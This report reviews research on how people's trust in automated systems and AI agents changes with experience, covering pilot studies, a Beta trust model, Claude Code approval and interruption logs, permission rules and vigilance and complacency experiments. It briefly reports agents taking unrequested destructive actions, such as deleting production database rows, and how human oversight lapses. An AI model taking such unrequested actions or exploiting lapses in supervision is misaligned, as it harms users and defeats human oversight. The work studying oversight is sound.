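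The university study measured how reliable people thought the system was but did not count its mistakes, so the rise in trust could have corrected too much scepticism or been the start of overtrust.

Trust doesn't always grow. *Building trust in workplace information systems* (Müller, Nohe and colleagues, 2025) used the same four-survey design with 157 employees of four companies introducing new systems. Depending on the company, trust rose steadily, stayed flat, or fell steadily. Where it rose, employees thought better of both the system and the support around it, but only their opinion of the system was associated with trust at every survey. Four companies are too few to show which differences between them mattered, but the varied results show that getting used to software doesn't by itself explain the rise in trust at the university.

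### Learning from other people's experience

Some systems act so rarely that most users have almost no record of their own to go on. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control of a fighter aircraft when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and steers it out of danger. The Air Force put it into its F-16 fleet in September 2014 and planned a four-year field study of pilots' trust, as Lachance (2015), in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*, reported at the time. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, a presentation from the Air Force Research Laboratory, summarises three years of surveys and interviews:

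| | Surveyed | Interviewed | Had experienced an activation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 142 | 168 | about 10% | "highly variable", "moderate at best" |
| Year 2 | 100 | 131 | about 20% | "moderate to high" |
| Year 3 | 77 | 103 | about 34% | "very high and universal" |

About two thirds of the pilots in year three had never experienced the system taking over, but still trusted it. Lyons attributes much of their trust to "saves", cases where the system prevented a crash. A video of one student pilot's save became well known across the force. Pilots also learned about the system in training, practised a similar recovery that they triggered themselves, and came to find the warning symbols on their displays predictable.

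Pilots had reasons to doubt the system in the first year. It made many errors, few pilots understood it well, and some units flew with it switched off. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed pilots that year and concluded that most trusted it appropriately. These pilots kept a healthy scepticism and tended to blame its faults on hardware problems, so faults did not make them reject the whole idea.

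This evidence is encouraging, but it is reported in words, without average scores. The number of survey responses also fell by almost half between the first year and the third, so part of the rise may be due to sceptics no longer answering.

I would be cautious about carrying it over to agents for another reason.

People notice when an automated system saves a pilot's life, but they rarely notice when an agent writes a correct firewall rule. The stories engineers share about agents are therefore probably mostly about failures, such as deleted databases.

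The closest long-term case to an AI agent is a delivery-planning system. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) draws on interviews with logistics experts who had worked with it for several years, some of them since its introduction. They had come to trust it even though they could list its imperfections. They also overrode some of its correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being, and in a log those overrides would look the same as distrust. These interviews rely on memory and leave out planners who quit because they disliked the system.

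In these cases, trust rose most when people were first learning what the system did, and again when they learned more about it, such as from a training course or a story about a save. Months of uneventful use seem to have raised it less.

### What a single failure does

Guo and Yang's *Beta model* of trust describes how successes and failures add up. It keeps two running totals, α for evidence that the system works and β for evidence that it doesn't:

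trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. The starting values of α and β represent what the person believed before using the system.

Suppose the engineer starts with α = 4 and β = 2, so that her trust is 0.67, and that a failure counts five times as much as a success (w_s = 1, w_f = 5). These numbers are only illustrative. After 20 successes, her trust is 24/26, or 0.92. One failure cuts it to 24/31, or 0.77. She then needs 60 more successes to get back to 0.92, three times as many as it took to get there the first time. In general, the number of successes needed to make up for one failure is

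(α × w_f) / (β × w_s)

with α and β taken just before the failure. If she weighted successes and failures equally, the same failure would only cut her trust to 0.89, and 12 successes would repair it.

The model reproduces the slowing growth in the cruise control study. From the same starting point, the first five successes raise trust by 15 points and the next five by 6. The model also helps explain why experienced users' trust is hard to reduce. After 200 successes, a failure lowers the engineer's trust by only about 2 points, although a full recovery would take another 510 successes. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis that combines laboratory experiments with interviews, found that people became more tolerant of an AI system's errors as they got to know it. The thesis adds that this tolerance may not always be appropriate.

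People give some failures more weight than others. *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) describes people as overly sensitive to occasional AI errors even when overall performance is good, which corresponds to a high w_f. But surprise seems to matter a lot. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a dissertation on in-vehicle automation, includes a driving experiment in which some drivers learned about the system's limitations in advance and others discovered them on the road. Unexpected failures lowered trust over time. The F-16 pilots who blamed faults on hardware also had, in effect, a reason to give those failures less weight.

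Trust also depends on the order of successes and failures, which the Beta model can't represent. The model only adds up evidence, so trust ends at 0.77 whether one failure comes before or after 20 successes. The thesis found that some early experiences anchor people's behaviour, so they rely on a system too much or too little for a while after its performance changes. Chen and Sadeh (2024) followed 51 gig drivers using an AI scheduling tool and found that both first impressions of its accuracy and later use shaped trust. A review from the Technical University of Munich, summarised in TUM's *Trust in automated driving systems*, similarly concludes that the sequence and perceived quality of use matter as well as its duration.

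Results also differ on how closely trust follows accuracy when experiments vary it. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2023) asked people to estimate prison sentences in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI model, and trust was significantly higher when the model was accurate. In the experiment with blue and orange squares described earlier, the aid's accuracy rose or fell by 50 percentage points without a detectable change in trust ratings. People may recognise a bad adviser more easily than a gradual change in one they already know. These experiments are short. The thesis includes one with four sessions over two weeks, and Gupta and Bernstein had 201 people search for housing with an intelligent recommendation system in three sessions within a week.

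#### Differences between people, and time away

In *The Interaction Gap*, Hunter, Konishi and colleagues had 25 people supervise a simulated self-driving car for about 45 minutes. The car braked smoothly at 60 to 100 percent of the junctions, depending on the drive. Everyone saw the same mix of good and bad braking, in varying orders. Trust rose in 17 people, fell in 7 and stayed the same in one, so no single pair of weights would describe all of them.

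When the participants came back a week later, 12 of the 17 whose trust had risen during the first session trusted the car less than at the end of that session, and 6 of the 7 whose trust had fallen trusted it more. The change during the session and the change over the week were negatively correlated (−0.57). Hunter and colleagues suggest that people forget some of the trust or distrust they have gained.

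Measurement error could also explain the negative correlation between the two changes. The rating at the end of the first session is added when calculating the first change and subtracted when calculating the second, so someone who happened to answer a little too high that day would seem to gain trust and then lose it. If the ratings were only independent noise around a constant level, the expected correlation would be −0.5. Hunter and colleagues also cite an experiment with a flawless automated car in which trust did not change significantly over an eight-week break. It therefore remains unclear whether operators trust their agents less after a month's leave.

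### Failures nobody notices

In the Beta model, a failure lowers trust only if the operator notices it. A failure she misses looks like a success, so it raises her trust. If an agent fails at a rate p and she notices a share d of the failures, then in the long run, with failures weighted w times as heavily as successes, her trust approaches

(1 − pd) / (1 − pd + w × pd)

With w = 5, this gives:

| Share of failures noticed | Agent right 98% of the time | Agent right 90% of the time |
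|---|---|---|
| All | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| A quarter | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| A tenth | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If we take trust to be the share of changes an operator expects to be right, an operator who notices every failure undertrusts both agents, because she gives failures too much weight. One who notices a quarter of the failures trusts both agents almost exactly the right amount, because the failures she misses offset the extra weight she gives to those she sees. It would be unwise to count on this. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla users and found that drivers became complacent over time. An operator who starts to notice fewer failures moves down the table towards the bottom row, where she cannot tell the two agents apart.

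Knowing about a weakness in advance gives only limited protection. In the driving dissertation, drivers tended to forget limitations they had heard about but never encountered, and their situational awareness was already worse on the second drive. An engineer who reads in week one that her agent is weak at database migrations, then sees no bad migration for three months, may well forget the warning.

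### Do people start out trusting language models?

The university staff's trust began near the middle of the scale and rose from there. People who take advice from a language model seem to start with much higher trust.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 123 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. The students got 49 percent right, about the same as guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", which was in fact OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for. Over the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, and the students saw the correct answer after each conversation.

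In the first conversation, before the model had a track record, 80 percent of students whose model was always right adopted its answer when it disagreed with them. So did 77 percent of those whose model was right half the time and 56 percent of those whose model was always wrong. By the fourth conversation, the figures were 95, 54 and 35 percent. Jones and colleagues conclude from their four experiments that reliance tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of inaccuracy. In this experiment, reliance on the accurate model also rose, but because it started at 80 percent, it could rise by at most 20 points.

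For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose a question that each student was unsure about. Even after four wrong answers in a row, the always-wrong model persuaded 61 percent of its students, compared with about 40 percent who would have switched by chance. Those students had learned not to trust the model, later rating its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but many still followed it.

A second experiment, with 128 students, didn't show participants the correct answers, and they no longer followed good models more often than bad ones. Across the experiments, people who got feedback followed helpful models 67 percent of the time and unhelpful ones 21 percent. Without feedback, they followed helpful models 38 percent of the time and unhelpful ones 48 percent. This is roughly what the bottom row of the table predicts for people who notice no failures.

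The conversations in the first experiment lasted just over a minute on average, and the students knew little that would help them judge the model's arguments. An engineer knows far more about firewalls than these students knew about physics puzzles, and she can test a rule before approving it. But her position is more like theirs when the consequences of a change take months to appear.

Longer studies of language model users have found mixed results. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 49.3 percent of students said their trust in the coding assistant Copilot had risen after an introductory lecture, and 16.9 percent said it had fallen. After extended use, a larger share reported a fall. Students who had used Copilot before did not differ significantly from the others. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of chatbots over several sessions, participants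 found their chatbot more competent and useful as the sessions went on, in every version the researchers tested. The results may differ because bad code often fails when someone runs it, while users may never discover that a chatbot's answer was bad.

Other panels are harder to interpret. Perceived reliability rose over three surveys in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), but the surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, so the rise may only reflect who answered. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes a larger American panel whose members were asked six times about their favorite language model, partly to test whether bad experiences affect trust more than good ones. The panel shrank from 1,007 people to 434, so it may have the same problem.

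### When the system changes

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) lists software updates among the influences on trust that researchers still need to study over time. The best evidence so far comes from Tesla's driver assistance, which the company updates frequently in cars already on the road. *Dynamic Trust Formation in AI-Enabled Automation*, a case study in the *Information Systems Journal*, analysed drivers' posts on a Tesla forum over time. Drivers kept revising their trust as they gained experience and information, and ended up with what the study calls compartmentalised trust. A driver might, for example, trust the car to keep its lane on a motorway but not to handle a junction. This is close to what Lee and See call functional specificity, and is a sensible response to a product that improves unevenly.

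Drivers with similar experiences reacted very differently. In an LSE Business Review summary of their paper *Trust and risky technologies* (2019), Koskinen and colleagues described three groups on a Tesla forum. Some drivers had learned how Autopilot was likely to misbehave and prepared for it, and they trusted the system as much as before or more. Others kept using it warily and found it stressful. A third group stopped using it in certain situations or altogether. People who post on a forum are not typical drivers, so the forum can't show how common each reaction is, but the same update could plausibly produce all three within one team of engineers. *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of Tesla drivers, found lower trust in Autopilot among those who had experienced unexpected behaviour, although trust increased over time whether or not drivers had experienced it.

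The evidence conflicts on whether frequent improvement helps trust. The logistics experts said that inconsistencies and constant efforts to improve their planning system had disrupted their trust by making the system harder to understand and control. But in follow-up interviews by Müller and colleagues, companies named continuous improvement as a way to build trust. The F-16 pilots may help reconcile these findings. In the second year, their trust was moderate to high, and they worried about a new kind of nuisance activation. By the third, they found the system understandable and knew that a fix was coming, and their trust had risen to very high. Users can easily welcome an update that removes a fault they have complained about, but they have to learn the system again when its behaviour changes for reasons they cannot see.

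None of this shows how quickly trust catches up with a change in reliability, but the Beta model gives an idea of how slow it could be. Suppose the engineer has seen 5,000 clean changes in six months, and then an update lowers the agent's success rate to 90 percent. Even if she notices every failure, her trust is still 0.98 after a week and 0.92 after five weeks. If she had reset to her original α = 4 and β = 2 on the day of the update, it would have dropped to 0.64 within the first week. People probably give recent events more weight than the model does, which would speed up the adjustment. But they also miss failures, and if she notices only a quarter of them, her trust after the first week is 0.99.

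Trust also adjusts slowly when an agent improves. Suppose the operator has seen 100 firewall rules, of which 11 were wrong, and her trust in the agent's firewall rules is 0.62. The vendor then fixes the problem completely. At 20 rules a week, her trust rises only to 0.77 after five weeks and 100 correct rules. She will keep checking rules that no longer need checking unless someone tells her what changed and she has a reason to believe them.

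## What do usage records show about the people who supervise AI agents?

Agent software logs every approval, refusal and interruption, so the companies that sell it can see what their customers do as well as what they say. These logs are direct evidence of how people supervise agents, and some cover months of ordinary work. But nearly all the published logs come from programming, and the most detailed come from Anthropic, which sells the agent it studies.

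### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users of Claude Code by how many sessions they had behind them. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 percent. Experienced users also stopped the agent more often while it was working. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

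The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, so the right-hand end of the curve represents very heavy users.

The longest turns also grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth, whereas better models alone would have caused a jump with each release. It suggests that some users were building trust, attempting harder tasks, or benefiting from product improvements. But only one turn in a thousand is that long, and the median stayed at around 45 seconds, so these figures show how much freedom a few people give the agent and very little about the typical operator.

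### Selective supervision or lost attention?

Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed their strategy. New users approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, the engineer with the server agent has stopped approving certificate renewals one by one but still watches for bad firewall rules. She might also have turned the prompts off because she was tired of them, and now interrupts only when she happens to notice a problem. Both explanations fit the rise in auto-approval and in interruptions, but they predict different things elsewhere:

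| | If experienced users supervise selectively | If they have stopped reading |
|---|---|---|
| Work they let run without prompts | Mostly low-risk, such as changes to test machines | Risky work as well |
| What makes them interrupt | Mistakes visible only to someone following the work | Obvious trouble, such as an agent that hangs |
| Catch rate for serious errors | Steady or rising | Falling |
| After an update makes the agent worse | Interruptions soon rise | Interruptions rise once something breaks |

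The rise in interruptions per turn is the main evidence for selective supervision, but it may partly reflect experienced users letting the agent do more in each turn. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an instruction from someone who seemed to be a novice at the task led to about 5 actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differ by as much, the rise from 5 to 9 interruptions per 100 turns is a fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. This comparison is rough because expertise at a task is not the same as experience with the agent, but interruptions per action may well have fallen.

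Users who approve actions by hand can also stop an action by refusing it. Suppose the agent shows the engineer three approval prompts per turn and she refuses 7 percent of them, which means she refuses something in about 20 percent of turns. If she then turns the prompts off and interrupts in 9 percent of turns, she steps in less than half as often as before, even though her interruption rate has gone up.

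People interrupt agents for different reasons. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and Anthropic reports that in 32 percent the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, which usually requires following the work. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, which people can often notice without reading anything. These figures combine all users, so they don't show which kind of interruption becomes more common with experience.

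An independent dataset shows no rise in interruptions over time. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5 percent of turns, and this rate was stable over the eight months of data, even though the share of sessions in which agents wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20 percent to over 50 percent. The study tracked interruptions by date, not by each person's experience, so this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's curve.

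Users still corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46 percent of prompts, and they did so about as often when the agent was writing all the code. This suggests they were actively supervising, at least for problems that show up when someone runs the program.

### Why the records cannot decide

Average auto-approval, like average trust, can rise just because the more cautious people leave. Suppose 100 people try an agent. Twenty are bold and auto-approve 60 percent of their sessions from the start, and eighty are cautious and auto-approve 10 percent, so the average is 20 percent. If 16 of the bold users and 9 of the cautious ones reach session 750, the average among them is 42 percent. Something like this could be happening, because people who often give up on a session seem likelier to give up on the product. Anthropic found that when sessions ran into trouble,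 novices abandoned 19 percent of them without having produced any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. We can't tell from that study whether those novices stopped using the product, because its roughly 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each.

The agent and the work also changed over time, so a user's 700th session often involved a newer model and a different kind of task than the 10th. From October 2025 to April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27 percent. Among Anthropic's own employees, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Employees may have intervened less because the agent got more right, which would be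 sensible, or because they were paying less attention.

Default settings also affect how often people auto-approve. During the autonomy study, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic notes that some of the rise in auto-approval may therefore come from people setting up the product the way they wanted it. On August 14, 2026, the company made automatic review the default for new sessions on several plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Someone who approves nothing by hand may now be someone who never opened the settings.

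The logs don't record which actions were wrong, which is their biggest gap. The closest substitute is a set of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026 and a model then graded for harm. In 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, Anthropic found an action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Either the user or one of the user's standing rules had allowed it. But flagged sessions are unusual, and nobody counted the harmful actions that users refused, so this figure doesn't show what share of harmful actions users catch. Measuring that share requires planted errors, which Anthropic later used in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

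### Prompts, plans and permission rules

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 percent of approval prompts. In August, the company reported 97 percent. An approval rate can't show whether trust is calibrated without a count of the bad actions, but the increase is still puzzling because wider use of permission rules should have lowered the rate.

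Suppose the engineer's agent shows her 100 prompts a week. Eighty are for routine tests, which she always approves, and she refuses 7 of the other 20, so her approval rate is 93 percent. She then adds a rule that lets the agent run those tests without asking. She now sees only the other 20 prompts, still refuses 7, and her approval rate drops to 65 percent. Many users added such rules in 2026, yet the reported rate rose. The agent may have improved, the remaining prompts may have become safer, or users may have become less careful. Neither post explains its method, so Anthropic may also have counted differently.

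Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, 13 times the rate for individual actions. Anthropic thinks this is because people look harder at plans, which fits its finding that users make about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. However, plans are also easier to disagree with, because there are usually several reasonable ways to do a job and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a better one. Most commands that carry out an approved plan should be fine. The difference in rejection rates therefore shows that users still exercise judgement, but not that they should refuse more commands. Still, an engineer could reject a plan to move a database during office hours, approve the revised plan, and then miss the one command in forty that deletes the old copy too early.

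Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed any command. Another 43 percent had rules allowing programs such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent to allowing any command because a Python script can do almost anything a direct command can. Sixty-two percent of users had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

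A permission rule can stay in force after the judgement behind it has changed. If the engineer allows all Python scripts in week three because the agent has only used them for tests, the rule still applies in month six, when the agent uses them to change live servers. Even if she trusts the agent less by then, she keeps relying on it as much as before until she remembers to change the rule.

Some users have good reasons to want fewer prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, which the paper explains as a way to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The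 reports don't show whether automatic approval is more dangerous than manual approval, because nobody knows how many sessions of each kind ended without trouble.

Programmers' accounts of how they handle permission requests support both explanations. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use agents and surveyed another 115. Of those surveyed, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 31.8 percent said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably. But 76.6 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said they did so when a request was unexpected.

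These accounts are roughly what selective supervision would look like, but they are self-reports, and few people like to admit to clicking through security prompts. Some interviewees did admit it. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing that the requests were all similar. Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may come from fatigue.

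### More output than anyone can read

The most detailed figures on human attention come from Anthropic's own workforce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Agents' hours had first exceeded employees' hours in March. According to Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, the researchers counted only sessions that employees had started themselves, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed that every employee works 40 hours a week. They counted parallel agents separately, so ten agents running for an hour count as ten hours. The ratio is therefore a better guide to how much there is to supervise than to how much useful work the agents did.

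Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the report's estimates by department:

| Department | Hours needed to read one week of agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

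At the assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, an engineer who spent 40 hours reading would get through about 9 percent of the output. Much of the output probably doesn't need reading, such as drafts that the agent later replaced, but checking the rest takes longer than reading it.

These numbers change why it matters which of the two explanations is right. Even a conscientious engineer with this much output has to leave most of it unread, so the important question is whether she reads the right parts. Her agents may not help her choose them. One Anthropic engineer complained that agents ask for trivial things as urgently as important ones, like a child who treats an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger as equal emergencies.

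*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent about 80 percent of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person. People may have spent some of that time in meetings or dealing with other agents rather than reading. But a queue of idle agents puts pressure on employees to answer quickly, and Salerno's interviewees approved more carelessly when they were in a hurry.

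Employees have responded by working on how they supervise agents, which the report calls "meta-work". They write reusable instructions for agents, build dashboards to monitor them, and set up agents to review other agents. The share of interactive sessions spent on this rose from 10 to 22 percent, and it reached 29 percent in infrastructure, the department whose work is probably closest to the server engineer's. An automatic classifier estimated these shares from 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, and they are shares of sessions, not of working time. An engineer who watches a dashboard instead of the agent's commands has to trust the dashboard too, and so needs to know how often it misses something.

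So far, the report shows no sign that this has made the code worse. Wilmers and colleagues compared agent-written and handwritten code that the same person had committed in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Park reports that people deleted or reverted the agent-written code no more often. This is the most favorable evidence for selective supervision in any of these records, but it doesn't account for faults that nobody has found.

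Results from an automated scanner, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, are less reassuring. In the public sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines where the agent had written virtually all the code, 0.15 where people and agents had shared the writing, and 0.12 where people had written all of it. Different projects and programmers may account for some of the gap, and Anthropic's engineers may review more carefully than the average volunteer. But an operator who interrupts only when something looks wrong would miss a weakness that lets an attacker in without affecting how the program runs.

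### Other companies and other kinds of work

Records from other companies are more limited and also cover programming. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, says that its automatic reviewer blocks around 4 percent of the actions it checks, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7 percent of chats that use it. These figures measure how often the software interrupts people, but not how carefully they respond. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, cites a study by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Programmers in that study also had the agent do some of the work of understanding and validating code, so they relied partly on the agent for evidence about its own work.

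No company seems to have published comparable records for server operations, customer service or finance. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around Claude. Interviews like these can't show how often people approve or stop an agent's actions.

Anthropic's sample of almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built is the nearest thing to usage data from other industries. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, and customer service and finance for a few percent each. A person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of the actions, but that figure is probably too high because the classifier used to detect human involvement sometimes mislabeled actions that had none. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67 percent) than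 in the simplest ones (87 percent), perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Anthropic had no reliable way to link these actions into sessions, so it could not tell whether anyone's supervision changed with experience.

Results from programming may not carry over to other fields. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but Anthropic expects that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. That could make people slower to hand work over, or they could hand it over just as quickly and discover the mistakes later. Some usage data does cover server operations. Deploying, configuring and monitoring software made up 21 percent of Claude Code sessions by April 2026, but the published approval and interruption rates don't separate those sessions from the rest.

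## Why do people stop noticing the rare failures of a reliable system?

Usage records show experienced users letting agents do more without approval, but nobody counted how many of those actions were wrong. In laboratory experiments, psychologists schedule the failures, so they know when each one happens. Since the 1940s they have found several reasons why people miss rare failures, mostly by studying people who watch radar displays, fly simulated aircraft or search luggage. None of the experiments in this section involved AI agents, and most lasted between half an hour and a few sessions. The longest studies followed drivers of partly automated cars for four weeks.

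### Attention falls during a watch

The Royal Air Force suspected that its radar operators missed more signals as a watch went on, and asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer step around a blank dial and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

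People may miss rare failures because watching for them is hard work, and they run short of the attention it requires. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) reached this conclusion in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, after measuring how much workload and stress people reported during two kinds of vigilance task. They rejected the explanation that the task is so dull that people stop trying. If they are right, an operator who misses something late in a shift may be trying as hard as she was at the start.

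The decrement develops within minutes, and people recover from it with rest. It could explain why the engineer with the server agent misses a bad change at the end of an afternoon. But she sleeps between shifts, so it can't by itself explain why she catches fewer bad changes in month six than in week one.

### Steady automation gets less scrutiny

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

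After about 20 minutes, people using automation whose reliability stayed constant were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. Both groups had been watching for the same length of time, so the vigilance decrement (the decline in attention during long monitoring) can't alone explain the difference. High reliability can't fully explain it either, because the constant group included people whose automation was consistently unreliable. People seem to check a system less once its performance becomes predictable, and to keep checking if its performance changes often enough for them to notice.

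Participants whose only task was to monitor the system detected its failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable. In this experiment, constant reliability led people to miss failures only when they also had other work.

Real systems fail much less often than those in laboratory tasks, which have to produce enough failures to measure. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, used reliability closer to realistic levels. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring an automated display. In the second study, they had only one automation failure to detect over three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring, and people grew steadily worse at monitoring highly reliable systems as they gained experience with them. The decline was steeper when the display was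 harder to interpret. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, also examined these influences in two studies.

These results are the closest laboratory match to the engineer's six months, although they cover only three sessions. Bailey also found that people who reported more trust in the automation monitored it worse. Trust may make people check less, but people who check less also see fewer failures, which could raise their trust.

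According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both novices and experts become complacent, and simple practice doesn't overcome their complacency.

### People miss rare targets because they are rare

This problem also occurs without automation. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people searching images for a target miss it more often when few of the images contain one, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes many later experiments in which miss rates rose from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent when researchers made the target rarer and changed nothing else.

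Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 40 to 60 percent of the images contained a target with one in which 1 to 30 percent did. When targets were rare, people's criterion, as measured in signal detection theory, rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their d′ did not change reliably. This means they could still recognise a target but needed more evidence before reporting one. They also raised fewer false alarms. Another part of the theory is that people set a shorter limit on how long they will search before deciding that nothing is there.

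The shift was no smaller for professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners than for novices. But the true average may be less than 1.8, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

#### Is it a mistake to want more evidence?

Suppose a reviewer misses 10 percent of bad items and wrongly stops 10 percent of good ones when half of all items are bad. Her d′ is about 2.56. Then the share of bad items drops to 2 percent. If misses and false alarms cost the same, the best threshold by the earlier formula is 49, the ratio of good items to bad ones. The best criterion is the natural logarithm of that threshold divided by d′:

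ln(49) / 2.56 ≈ 1.5

With that criterion, she misses 59 percent of the bad items. So a reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible should miss even more of them than people do in these experiments.

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls from 49 to 4.9, and a reviewer following the best policy misses about 25 percent. A reviewer who misses 30 or 40 percent is approving too readily. For a firewall rule that exposes a customer database, a miss is probably much more than ten times as bad as a false alarm.

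#### Some errors are rarer than others

People also miss rare kinds of target more often than common ones. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

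An agent's mistakes probably have a similar distribution. If the engineer often sees the agent give a program too much memory, she may become good at catching that mistake but miss the one rule in two thousand that opens a database to the internet. Her overall catch rate could be high even if she missed most of the errors that worry her company most. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined used a prevalence of 2 to 5 percent, so they provide little direct evidence about errors as rare as one in two thousand.

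Some misses are slips of the hand. After pressing the "nothing there" key many times in a row, people sometimes press it again before they can stop themselves. They catch some of these mistakes if they can correct their last answer. Someone who has approved 200 prompts in a row may make the same kind of slip.

#### What feedback does

When people searched images for rare targets, telling them after every image whether they were right increased the shift in criterion by almost one standard deviation compared with no feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that constant feedback teaches people how rare the target is, because almost all of it confirms that there was nothing to find. Summaries after each block of images had no reliable effect, but that evidence comes from a single publication.

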